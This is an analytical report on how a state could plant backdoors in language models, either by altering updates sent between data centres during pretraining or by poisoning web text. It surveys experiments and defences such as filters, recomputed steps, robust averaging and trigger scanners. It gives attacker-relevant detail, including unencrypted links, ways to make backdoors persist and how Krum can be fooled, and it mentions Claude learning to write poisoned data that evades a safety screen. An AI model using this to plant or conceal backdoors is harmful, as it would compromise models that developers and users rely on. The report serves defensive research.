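Blocking traffic between sites can help an attacker who already controls one of them. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps training when learners drop out, and in most of its experiments the syncer needed an update from only one learner before it could change the master copy. Someone who cut off seven of eight sites would leave the remaining site to supply the whole update. But a developer would soon notice that seven sites had stopped responding, and the attacker would still need to control an endpoint.

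An attacker who controls an endpoint may not want to alter updates. A server that holds unencrypted updates usually holds the weights too, and may give access to the training data or the training software. Tampering with any of these could be simpler and more dependable than calculating false numbers at every step. A router may offer only the passing traffic, so altering updates could still be the best choice for an attacker who has got no further. It therefore matters whether protection covers each link separately or the whole path from server to server.

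### Mistakes, stolen keys and links left open

The argument assumes that the encryption is on, and operators of a large network have many chances to get this wrong. Some routers have a setting that keeps the connection up by letting unencrypted traffic through when the two ends can't agree on a key. Traffic may also move to a backup route with different settings. Azure's private ExpressRoute connections, which join a customer's premises to Microsoft's network, don't encrypt traffic by default in their usual form. A developer that trained partly in its own building and partly on Azure would have to add the encryption itself.

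A lapse like this helps an eavesdropper more than someone trying to plant a backdoor. An hour of readable traffic might contain the whole model, so a patient state could leave a tap in place and wait. To alter updates in that hour, an attacker would need equipment already installed in the line and false updates ready to suit the model at that point in training. If the behaviour takes many steps to teach, as seems likely when the receiver limits the size of each change, the lapse would also have to last for much of the training run.

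Stolen keys are a more serious exception. The devices on a MACsec link change their working keys often, but they commonly protect the exchange of those keys with a longer-lasting secret. Anyone who has that secret can follow each change and produce valid tags. The attacker could then leave the developer's systems and do all the tampering from the cable, leaving no malicious program on any router or server for an investigator to find. Juniper's firewalls show that a state might not need to steal the keys if it can corrupt how a device generates them.

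But this plan combines the difficulties of both approaches. The secret is stored in the routers and the systems that manage them, so stealing it usually means breaking into an endpoint first. The attacker must then put equipment into a cable and keep it running at full speed for weeks. The only clear advantage over staying in the endpoint is that the developer's security team is less likely to detect the attack. Replacing the secret during the run would end the attack, and encryption between servers would defeat it even if the stolen secret still worked.

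Speed is a weak reason to leave a long link unencrypted. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to a frame, about 0.4 per cent of a 9,000-byte one, and routers do the encryption in dedicated hardware. Decoupled DiLoCo needs so little bandwidth that one or two ordinary processor cores could encrypt its traffic from server to server. Conventional training is harder to protect because its chips exchange data directly with one another at enormous rates, and the common methods for doing so were designed without encryption. A developer might therefore encrypt only at the edge of each site, which would let every device inside that edge read and change the updates.

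Short links may be the most exposed. Microsoft and Google both describe encryption that begins where their physical control ends, so fibre between two buildings on one campus may be unencrypted, even when it carries the same gradients as a cable to another state. An intruder would have to get past the fences and guards or recruit someone who works there, but might not need an encryption key.

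## Experiments that planted backdoors through altered updates

An intruder who gets past the encryption still has to work out what update would plant a backdoor in the model. Most of the evidence on how hard that is comes from federated learning, in which many parties train one model together without sharing their data. Google uses it for word suggestions on its phone keyboard. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed and sends back an update, and the server averages the updates into a new model.

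The typed messages never leave the phones, which protects privacy but prevents the server from checking how a phone computed its update. Anyone who takes over a phone can send any numbers they choose.

### One update from one participant

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a single false update could be enough to plant a backdoor. They tested an image classifier with 2.7 million weights, trained by 100 participants, and a next-word predictor with 10 million weights, for which some 83,000 Reddit users stood in for phone owners. Both models are tiny by current standards. One backdoor made the classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and others made the predictor finish a particular sentence with a word the attacker had chosen.

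The dishonest participant trained a copy of the model that contained the backdoor, then enlarged its update to offset the averaging. Immediately afterwards, the backdoor worked almost every time, and the shared model was as accurate as before on ordinary inputs. A participant who only poisoned its own data and then computed its update correctly failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

Data poisoning could work over many rounds, but it took far more participants. For the word predictor, false updates from 8 of about 80,000 participants brought the backdoor to 50 per cent accuracy. The paper gives the number of data poisoners needed to match this as 400 in its introduction, but as 2.5 per cent of participants in its results, which would be about 2,000.

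Part of this advantage came from the experiment's setup. Each data poisoner controlled only one user's posts, and averaging the updates from the 100 participants in a round diluted their effect. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages isn't limited to one participant's share of the data. The server also accepted updates of any size. When the team had the server cap the size of updates and add random noise, the attack remained effective only if the attacker controlled about 5 per cent or more of the participants in a round.

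Five per cent of the updates would come from many devices if thousands of phones were training a model, but if eight data centres train it, each supplies 12.5 per cent. A limit on the size of updates might therefore do less to stop an intruder on one of eight links than to stop one phone in a thousand.

### How long the backdoor lasts

Once the attacker stops, the honest participants' updates gradually erase the backdoor, at a speed that depends partly on when it was planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the first rounds soon disappeared, while those planted when the model had nearly finished learning lasted a long time. Early in training, the model is learning patterns that all the participants' data share, so the honest updates are large and push in similar directions. Later updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and cancel out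 when averaged.

An intruder in a pretraining run would therefore do better to act late, but might not be able to choose when to have access.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, measured how long backdoors last in a harder setting, where the server limited the size of every update. The attacker controlled one of the ten devices in a round. The existing method needed 40 rounds to plant all the backdoors they tried. After the attacker left, the method's success rate in a word predictor fell below 50 per cent within 11 rounds and to zero within 24.

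They then stored the backdoor in weights that honest participants seldom change. Its success rate stayed above 50 per cent for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The attacker has to see the latest combined update to find those weights. Every participant in federated learning receives this update, but an intruder between data centres would have to read the traffic that carries it back.

Later backdoors last longer, at least in small image models. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a test in which the attackers took part for 400 rounds. After they left, the newest backdoor remained strong while older ones, including Neurotoxin's, declined. NIST's statement that most such backdoors fade is still a fair summary of the research, but a developer shouldn't rely on a backdoor fading.

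Backdoors in language models fade too. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical ones lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. The attackers worked on the model directly and had no part in the later training. The loss was smaller when the trainers used methods meant to stop a model forgetting its earlier skills.

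These figures are hard to convert into pretraining steps. A round in the phone experiments might consist of ten devices each training on a few hundred short posts, whereas one pretraining step can cover millions of tokens. When Souly's team stopped poisoning Pythia, its backdoor declined gradually over 1,700 steps or more, so the word predictor's 24 rounds may well understate how long a backdoor would last in pretraining.

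### An attacker who controls only the messages

The attacker in these experiments is one of the participants. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) also consider an attacker who controls "only the communication" between the participants and the machine that combines their work, as an intruder on a link would, but their experiments don't reproduce that position. The experiments gave the attacker control of 12 of the 51 participants for the whole run and let it train a backdoored copy of the model after every round.

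The attacker kept its false updates within the normal spread of honest ones, which it estimated from the participants it controlled. Plain averaging gave a fair amount of protection. The trigger worked on 36.9 per cent of handwritten digits and on 7.3 per cent of colour pictures, the latter below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten categories. Under three more elaborate rules designed to discard suspicious updates, it worked on 80 to 100 per cent of images. These rules discarded many honest updates and kept the false ones, so fewer honest updates remained to dilute the false ones.

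Larger changes to the updates overcame plain averaging, and in another run on the digits they raised the backdoor's success rate to 100 per cent. But an intruder who sees only one site's updates would struggle to judge how large a change could be and still look normal.

### An attacker who holds part of a language model

Until recently, most of this research used small classifiers and word predictors. In April 2026, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model whose layers were split among several parties (*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*). Each party holds a consecutive block of layers, receives intermediate results from the party before it and passes its own results to the next.

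The team divided Llama 3.2 1B, an open model from Meta with about a billion weights, into four equal parts, each held by a different party, and gave the second part to the attacker. The parties then fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The attacker could read neither the users' requests nor the model's answers, because only the parties holding the first and last parts handle text. The attacker aimed to make the finished model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared.

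Before fine-tuning, the attacker used its own copy of the original model to prepare a backdoored version of the second part. During fine-tuning, it blended this version into the weights it was responsible for.

Without the trigger, about 80 per cent of the model's answers to harmful requests were safe, the same rate as after fine-tuning with no attack. With the trigger, only 6 per cent were safe. The backdoor hardly affected how well the model learned from the finance conversations, so the other parties would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The backdoor still worked in about 60 per cent of cases after further safety training, but the same training erased it when the attacker had inserted the whole change at the start instead of gradually.

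That 60 per cent is notable because clean training almost entirely removed the same payload when Zhang, Rando and colleagues, and later Sanderson's team, tried to plant it with poisoned data. Direct control of some of the weights may produce a backdoor that is harder to remove, but the three experiments cannot confirm this because they used different models and different amounts of safety training, and Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model.

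The attacker must have the original model and know exactly how the parties have divided it. Ersoy and colleagues argue that parties who fine-tune a model together have to use an open one, and that an attacker who didn't know the division could prepare a version for each possible part. Neither argument applies to a company's pretraining run, because the company's model is private and its weights change so much during pretraining that a modification prepared in advance would soon be out of date.

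This attacker also never forges a message, because it changes weights it is supposed to hold. No other party has a copy of the same layers, so there are no other versions to average with the attacker's. In a company's network, the equivalent would be an intruder on one of the training servers.

### A dishonest server and a dishonest neighbour

An attacker who controls the server that combines the updates is in an even better position. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attacker in federated fine-tuning. Four to six clients with medical, legal or mental health data trained a shared question-answering model with 7 billion or 8 billion weights. The server followed the rules during training and never saw the clients' data. Just before release, it fine-tuned the finished model so that answers to a particular kind of question would contain a hidden advertisement.

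It was hard for the server to plant the backdoor without making the model's other answers worse. In one medical test, an AI judge gave the clean model's answers 7.69 out of 10. When the server used examples generated by another AI model, the backdoor worked 93 per cent of the time, but the score for ordinary answers fell to 4.67. With public medical data, the backdoor worked only 32 per cent of the time. The server needed examples that resembled the clients' own data, and it could reconstruct them from the clients' updates. With these examples, the backdoor worked 95 per cent of the time and ordinary answers scored 7.41.

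In many other settings the success rate was close to 100 per cent, though with one model it was only 75 to 85 per cent on several tasks. The final fine-tuning took about six minutes. The server did this at the end because later honest updates would have weakened the backdoor. Further clean fine-tuning by the clients did gradually suppress it.

An intruder between data centres would find it harder to reconstruct training text than in this experiment, where each client's update was computed from about 4,000 tokens. At Pythia's batch size of two million tokens, each of eight sites would process 250,000 tokens per step, so any single passage would affect the update much less. But the intruder would have less need to reconstruct the text, because much of a pretraining corpus comes from the public web.

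In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker held the complete model and planted the backdoor by training it a little more, with no need to alter any updates. This supports the view that an intruder on an endpoint has easier options than falsifying the numbers sent between sites.

In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) removed the central server. Sixteen parties each fine-tuned an adapter, a small set of additional weights attached to a frozen language model, and averaged it with their neighbours' adapters after each round. One dishonest party trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained the trigger, and sent that adapter to its neighbours in every round.

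Across four combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate in the attacker's neighbours averaged 48 to 63 per cent by the end. In one of these settings, the rate reached 78 per cent in the worst-affected honest party, compared with a refusal rate of 5 per cent when nobody attacked. The honest parties had absorbed part of the backdoor through averaging and passed it on, although none of them had trained on a poisoned example.

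In the setting that Biswas and colleagues tracked over time, nothing much happened for the first twelve rounds, and then the success rate rose steeply. An attacker who lost access after ten rounds might have achieved nothing. (The team's own method of screening adapters cut the neighbours' average to at most 2.2 per cent.)

The payload also makes a large difference. In *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), up to four of ten participants were dishonest in every round, and the server averaged their updates with the rest. Across five attack methods, a backdoor that caused refusals worked 40 to 91 per cent of the time in a Llama model and 21 to 41 per cent in a Mistral model of similar size.

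When tested on harmful requests, the Llama model complied 43 to 57 per cent of the time with the trigger and 40 to 47 per cent without it. The attackers had damaged the model's safety training in general, which a tester would notice immediately, and had barely created a backdoor.

In one form of reinforcement learning, the parties exchange text instead of weights. Each party answers the same kind of question, and all of them train on the shared answers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, found that a dishonest party could plant a behaviour with a success rate of up to 100 per cent in as few as 50 rounds, using only poisoned answers to mathematics and coding tasks. This is data poisoning by an insider, so encryption between the parties would not prevent it.

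### A participant and an intruder on a link

All of these attackers have advantages that someone on a cable between two data centres may lack. They hold the current model or part of it, they send messages that the receiver expects and accepts, and most of them stay for the whole run or at least dozens of rounds. To match them, an outsider would need:

- a position from which the receiver will accept false numbers, which on a link with authenticated encryption means having the keys or controlling an endpoint;
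- a recent copy of the model, which an eavesdropper could assemble from Decoupled DiLoCo's traffic but not from the gradients that conventional training sends;
- detailed knowledge of the training system, including which numbers in a message belong to which weights and how the receiver will combine them;
- enough computing power to work out false updates for a very large model while training continues;
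- access at the right stage of training, for long enough to teach the behaviour;
- some way to check whether the model is learning it. A participant gets the new model back after every round and can simply test it.

A capable state might meet each of these conditions separately, but it would have to meet them all at once, in the same training run, until the backdoor is in place. An intruder who controls a training server meets several of them together, so the experiments are a better guide to what an attacker could do from an endpoint than from a network link.

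A company owns the training text at every site, so it can also investigate a suspicious update by recomputing it. A federated server cannot do this when the text is on other people's phones. Baruch and colleagues also point out that participants in federated learning have different kinds of data, so their honest updates vary widely, which makes a false one harder to detect. Updates from sites that draw their text from one shuffled corpus should vary less, although honest updates in Decoupled DiLoCo still point in nearly unrelated directions.

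Some differences favour the intruder. One link among four or eight carries a far larger share of the training than one phone among thousands. Designers of federated systems also expect some participants to be dishonest, whereas a company that trusts its own sites may not check their updates at all.

### No test on multi-site pretraining

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that planted a backdoor in a large language model by altering the updates sent between sites during pretraining. The closest work on larger-scale distributed training studies sabotage. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights on as many as 176 machines, and one test used 128 machines in different places. Each machine held part of the model. Some were set up to send noise, reversed signs or stale results, and the team tried to catch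 them before they ruined the training.

The most harmful attacks were the easiest to detect, and weaker ones sometimes went undetected. The undetected attacks did little damage, which is reassuring about sabotage but less so about backdoors, because a good backdoor doesn't affect the model's general performance.

No direct test exists, so planting a backdoor through altered updates could be harder than the published experiments suggest. The language models in those experiments had at most 8 billion weights, and almost all had already finished pretraining. Pretraining changes the weights far more than fine-tuning does, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw backdoors vanish early in training, when the weights were changing quickly. A behaviour planted in pretraining must also survive post-training. Systems such as Decoupled DiLoCo combine updates in ways that none of these experiments tested.

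Planting a backdoor through altered updates could equally be easier. An intruder with a copy of the model can reproduce any data attack, so the pretraining experiments with poisoned data give some idea of what false updates could do. The most effective agent backdoor in Hu's experiment took about 100 million tokens of poison, which an attacker would struggle to get into a corpus through the open web. At Pythia's batch size, an intruder who replaced the updates of one site in eight could deliver the equivalent of 250,000 poisoned tokens per step, reaching 100 million in 400 steps. This is only a rough calculation. Souly's team found that poison works less well when many poisoned examples share a batch, and a site whose updates reflected only poison might look very odd.

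Researchers could run the missing experiment in a single cluster by simulating the sites, pretraining a model of a few billion weights and falsifying the updates from one simulated site for a limited period. To make the results comparable with the work on poisoned data, they would have to post-train the model before measuring the attack success rate. They would also have to vary how much the attacker knows about the model, because every experiment so far has assumed an attacker who already holds at least part of it.

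## What defenders can detect

A developer can look for a backdoor in the pretraining data, the exchanged updates, the finished model and what the model does for customers. Checks on the data catch only poisoning, and checks on the updates catch only tampering with those updates. Checks on the finished model and its actions can catch both attacks, because both put the behaviour in the model's weights.

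### Searching the corpus

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it removes. Modest recall might seem sufficient against the 250-document attack, which failed with 100 documents. A filter that removed 60 per cent of the 250 would have stopped it. But an attacker who expects a filter can publish more. If the backdoor needs D documents in the corpus and the filter's recall is r, the number of documents that must reach the filter is

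D / (1 − r)

For 250 poisoned documents to get past the filter (D = 250), an attacker must plant 2,500 if the filter's recall is 90 per cent, 25,000 if it is 99 per cent and 250,000 if it is 99.9 per cent. The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in a year, so a state could produce even 250,000 documents, and only near-perfect recall would make the attack difficult.

A filter that catches nearly all poisoned documents usually flags many clean ones too. If a corpus has 10 billion documents and the filter wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, it will flag 10 million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. Reviewers would have to read about 40,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one they found. The developer could instead discard everything flagged and lose only 0.1 per cent of the corpus, but it would then never learn that anyone had attacked it.

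*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for fine-tuning data that calculates the gradient each example would produce. Poisoned examples train the model on the trigger as well as the ordinary task, so their gradients tend to spread more evenly over many directions than those of clean examples. On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the filter found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, but on one dataset more than 40 per cent of the examples it removed were clean.

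The filter is probably fast enough to use on a web corpus. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, 1,000 processors could check 10 billion examples in two to six days, though web pages are longer than the questions in these tests. The rarity of the poison is a bigger problem. The filter normally sets its threshold at the dip between two peaks in the scores, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones. This worked when at least 1 per cent of the data was poisoned, but 250 poisoned documents among billions would not produce a second peak. The filter would then use a fixed threshold, which nobody has tested on web text. Zhao and colleagues warn that a few missed examples may be enough to preserve a backdoor.

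Searching for suspicious strings would miss some poisoned data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues taught models with up to 1.4 billion weights to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. A standard quality classifier, however, flagged all of their poisoned samples. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues let Anthropic's model Claude practise against a safety screen until it could write training data that passed the screen and still made a small model misaligned.

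A filter may have much lower recall against an attacker who can practise on a similar filter than it has on known attacks. The misses would also come in groups, since a writing style that gets one poisoned document through will probably get the others through too.

### Recomputing updates

A developer can check an update by repeating the calculation that produced it. Authenticated encryption already reveals changes made to an update as it travels over a cable. Repeating the calculation can also reveal changes made inside an endpoint before the server encrypts the update.

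Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, describe such a check, which they call Proof-of-Training-Steps. A trainer reports the weights before and after one step, along with the batch of text and the settings. An auditor starts from the same earlier weights and repeats the step, but updates only the last layer or last few layers of the model. The auditor accepts the step if

‖w_auditor − w_trainer‖ < ε

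The bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, counting only the layers the auditor recomputed. The tolerance, ε, is based on repeated honest runs, which can differ slightly because of rounding. Because the auditor skips the earlier layers, checking a step takes about 30 per cent as much computation as training it.

The team fine-tuned four models with 0.5 billion to 1.5 billion weights, and had the trainer claim to use a clean batch while using a poisoned one. In three of the models, checking only the last layer exposed the false claim when 10 per cent of the batch was poisoned. The fourth needed 50 per cent, but recomputing a few more layers made smaller amounts detectable. With 10 per cent poison, a backdoor that caused refusals already worked in 16 to 56 per cent of triggered tests, depending on the model. When the trainer hid three additional poisoned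 steps, the distance between the weights more than tripled. These distances don't measure how often the check would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

A company training at several sites could apply the same idea to a random sample of steps. It would save the weights before each sampled step, the text that each site used and the updates that the combining machine received. If the company rechecks a share s of all steps and an intruder alters m of them, the chance of rechecking at least one altered step is

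1 − (1 − s)^m

Fully rechecking a random 1 per cent of training steps would add about 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. If an intruder replaced one site's updates for 400 steps, roughly the number needed to deliver as much poison as the agent experiment used, there would be a 98 per cent chance that the sample included at least one altered step. That chance would fall to 1 per cent if the intruder altered only one step. The recheck could also miss a change small enough to fall within the tolerance for differences between the original and recomputed updates. Decoupled DiLoCo's exact replay would allow a tolerance of zero.

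Seddik and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and their auditor needed the same hardware as the trainer. A developer would also need to keep the records and recheck the calculations on machines that an intruder in the training network couldn't reach. Even then, the method can't detect poisoned pretraining data, because the auditor would repeat the calculation with the same poisoned document.

### Robust averaging

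A machine that combines updates can also try to limit the harm from false ones without recomputing anything. Blanchard and colleagues, who proved that one dishonest contributor can control a plain average, proposed a replacement called Krum. Suppose n participants send updates and at most f of them are false. Krum gives each update a score:

score(i) = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to g_i

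The defense scores each update and uses only the one with the lowest score. A false update that lies far from the honest ones gets a high score and has no effect.

Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so a developer needs at least five sites to tolerate one bad one, and with eight sites it can tolerate two. A federation of thousands of phones meets this condition easily, and its server can't check updates by recomputing them instead. A company with five sites would discard four-fifths of its computing work at every step because Krum keeps only one update, although versions that average several of the best-scoring updates waste less. The company's sites also probably share software and administrators, so someone who broke into one might be able to enter the others and control more than f sites.

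The guarantee also requires honest updates to be close together relative to their length, but in Decoupled DiLoCo they point in nearly unrelated directions. Suppose four honest updates have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between any two is 2. A fifth, false update is half as long and at right angles to all of them, so its squared distance from each is 1.25. With n = 5 and f = 1, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest others. The false update scores 2.5 and the honest ones 3.25, so Krum, which picks the lowest score, would choose the false update and discard all four honest ones. Baruch and colleagues saw a related failure in practice, where their backdoor was more effective against rules meant to discard suspicious updates than against plain averaging.

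### Testing what an update does

CHORUS, the screening method that Biswas and colleagues developed for decentralised fine-tuning, tests how each adapter behaves instead of measuring its distance from the others. The receiving party loads the adapter into its own copy of the language model and shows the model a few worked examples, one of which pairs an arbitrary word with a refusal. A model whose adapter has a refusal backdoor copies this example much more readily than one with a clean adapter, even though the word isn't the real trigger. All the parties that received the adapter then vote on whether to reject it.

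A second test collects refusal sentences from the adapter and measures how much more likely each becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. If the adapter has memorised the sentence, the example makes little difference. In the main setting, the two tests missed 10 and 8 per cent of the attacker's adapters when used separately, but none when used together. Across all settings, CHORUS wrongly rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest adapters. An existing detector that the team adapted for comparison rejected more than a third of honest adapters and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

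These results are strong, but they depend on an honest majority among each party's neighbours, and both tests check specifically for refusals. The tests also need a model that can answer a prompt, so they can be run on an adapter attached to its base model but not on a gradient. Decoupled DiLoCo's central program could assemble a site's complete model from the fragments it receives and test that, but only once the model had trained enough to learn from examples in a prompt.

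### Scanning the finished model

A developer can't find a backdoor by trying every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^22 five-token sequences.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for a trigger by extracting some of the text a model has memorised. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts strings that recur in this output and tries each one in front of ordinary questions. It looks for strings that the model processes almost separately from the question and that make its answers more predictable and very different from usual. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates produces bad behaviour.

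A Microsoft team tested 47 backdoored models. The payload was a fixed hostile sentence in 41 of them and insecure code in the other six.

| Model | Weights | Fixed-sentence backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 | not tested |
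| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 | not tested |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | not tested |

The scanner found 88 per cent of the fixed-sentence backdoors, a higher share than either of two earlier methods found on the models used for comparison. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

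Detection was easier because part of a trigger was often enough to set off the payload. In the 270-million-weight model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. An attacker can train a model to ignore partial triggers, and Souly's team found that further training Pythia on clean data had much the same effect without anyone intending it.

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples formatted as conversations. Nobody appears to have tried the scanner on a model poisoned during pretraining, where the poison might be a few hundred web pages among billions. A marker that opens a user's turn may not make the model reproduce text from those pages. The final check also needs a measure of bad behaviour. The team wrote one for each of its two payloads, but a developer who didn't know what behaviour to expect would need many more.

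Triggers without fixed wording are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered the backdoor.

Backdoors planted through exchanged updates could be even harder for this kind of scanner to find. If the attacker calculated the false updates by training a copy of the model on poisoned text, the shared model might memorise some of that text too. But an attacker who changed the weights more directly might leave no poisoned examples to recover.

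Investigators can learn much more about a backdoor once they know its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal features of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights to distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off some of these features suppressed the payload, but the best features for detecting the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the payload.

### Comparing weights with an original

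In November 2026 Microsoft researchers showed that an attacker can backdoor a model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units inside it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes their method, Lazarus. In one agent with 8 billion weights, the attacker's command appeared in at least 98.8 per cent of triggered test sessions and in none of the untriggered sessions checked. Lazarus differs from both poisoning pretraining data and altering exchanged updates because the attacker must be able to rewrite the stored model, as an intruder on an endpoint might.

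Ordinary tests gave little sign of the edits. Two edited versions of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model scored 42.05 per cent on a test of agent tasks, down from 46.59 per cent before the edit, which is equivalent to solving 37 of 88 tasks instead of 41. A tester without the original score would have no reason to be suspicious.

Examining the weights revealed more. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. However, reliable detection requires the original weights, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while these edits make large changes in a few places.

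A developer can check that nobody altered a model between the end of training and its release by comparing the released model with a copy saved when training ended. This doesn't work for a backdoor learned during pretraining, because no clean version of the finished model ever existed. The closest substitute is to recompute individual training steps.

### Watching what the model does

A developer who can't find the trigger can still look for the payload. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ConfGuard* that backdoored models produce a fixed payload with unusual confidence. In normal text, the model's confidence regularly drops because several words would fit. Their monitor raises an alarm when the model gives its chosen token a probability above 99 per cent more than ten times in a row.

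One monitor detected nearly all triggered outputs in most tests on models with 7 billion to 8 billion weights, with few false alarms and almost no delay. But in the main tests, 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned, and the payload was always the same text. A payload that varies with the task, such as insecure code, gives the monitor much less to detect.

Controls on an agent's actions don't depend on how the model behaves internally. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running agent-written code in sandboxes (closed environments that keep a program away from the rest of the computer), restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions.

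A network rule that allowed connections only to approved addresses would stop the payload in Hu's experiment from downloading the attacker's script. If the script got through, a sandbox would keep it away from the company's files and passwords. A person asked to approve the command might also notice the unfamiliar address. These controls would work equally well if the backdoor had come from altered updates, or if there were no backdoor and the agent had made a mistake.

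Human approval is probably the weakest of the three. A command to download and run a script looks normal when an agent is setting up software, and people who approve dozens of such commands a day may stop reading them. Network rules can also fail, because an attacker could put the script on a public site that developers routinely allow.

Sandboxes and other security controls don't help much when the payload is in the agent's legitimate work. Code with a hidden flaw can run normally in a sandbox and then go into a product, and catching the flaw takes a separate code review. Biased answers or bad advice may never pass through any security control.

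### Evidence left behind

A blocked command can also help investigators find the trigger. If the developer has kept the input that led to the command, investigators can remove parts of that input until the payload stops appearing. They may have to run each version several times, because with Hu's rarer trigger, even the requests that worked produced the payload only about once in five tries.

Defenders who know the trigger can search the stored corpus for it. Deleting a poisoned page from the web doesn't remove it from the developer's copy or from Common Crawl's archive. From the documents, defenders could learn when the attacker published them, which sites carried them and perhaps who registered those sites, although a state can use intermediaries. Other developers could search their own corpora for the same text. The search would fail if the trigger never appeared in the poison, as in *Winter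 Soldier*, or if the developer had kept only a rewritten version of the pages.

If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random in the pretraining corpus, the first appears, on average, 0.4 per cent of the way through training, so a developer that wanted to remove the implant by returning to an earlier version of the model would have to repeat almost the whole run. Tampering with exchanged updates might be confined to a few weeks, in which case the developer could restart from a copy saved before the intrusion, if it knew when the intrusion began.

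Unlike poisoned pages, which remain in the stored pretraining data, altered updates leave no record unless the developer saves them. Saving every update is practical for some systems but not for others. Eight sites training a 12-billion-weight model with Decoupled DiLoCo would send about 800 terabytes over 100,000 steps, before compression. Eight sites exchanging full gradients for a trillion-weight model would send 1.6 million terabytes.

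If training can be replayed exactly, the developer can store a 32-byte cryptographic fingerprint of each update instead of the update itself, then check it later by recomputing the update and comparing fingerprints. If rounding differs between runs, the developer would have to keep complete updates for a sample of steps.

Investigators might find signs of the break-in, such as a malicious program on a server or login records showing the use of a stolen password. These would show that someone had access, but not what the model had learned. If a developer discovered an intruder in a router after training had finished, it might know which weeks to distrust. It would need saved weights, text and fingerprints from those weeks to tell whether the intruder had changed any updates or only copied them.

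## Which route a capable state would choose

A state could poison web pages cheaply, but it would have difficulty aiming the attack. Altering exchanged updates would make aiming easier but would be expensive, and nobody has tested the full attack. In the table, a dagger (†) marks ratings that are inferred because nobody has measured them directly.

| | Poisoned pretraining text | Altered updates |
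|---|---|---|
| Access | Easy. Anyone can publish a page, though filters reject most pages. | Hard. On an encrypted link, the attacker needs the keys or an endpoint.† |
| Cost | Low. One propaganda network put out 3.6 million articles in a year. | High. The attacker needs a lasting intrusion, a copy of the model and a lot of computing power.† |
| Stealth | Good before release, because ordinary tests found nothing. Worse afterwards, because the pages stay in the corpus. | Good if nobody saves or recomputes updates, but the break-in may leave traces.† |
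| Reliability | Low for any one attempt. A planted command often worked in a small model at 0.1 per cent poison and still worked occasionally at 0.0005 per cent.† | Unknown. Backdoors worked in federated learning, where the attacker is a participant.† |

Every rating for altered updates is an inference. The evidence on poisoned text is better, because *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. But the researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves, so any estimate of how likely an outsider's attempt is to work from start to finish is also a guess.

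### Three aims

If a state wanted many models to produce favorable text about its government, it would have to break into every developer separately to alter their updates, whereas the same published text can reach them all. Work by Waight and colleagues on Chinese state media suggests that this already happens.

The study also covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers. Models prompted in the local language were more favourable to the government in countries where the media was less free. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the effect isn't limited to China.

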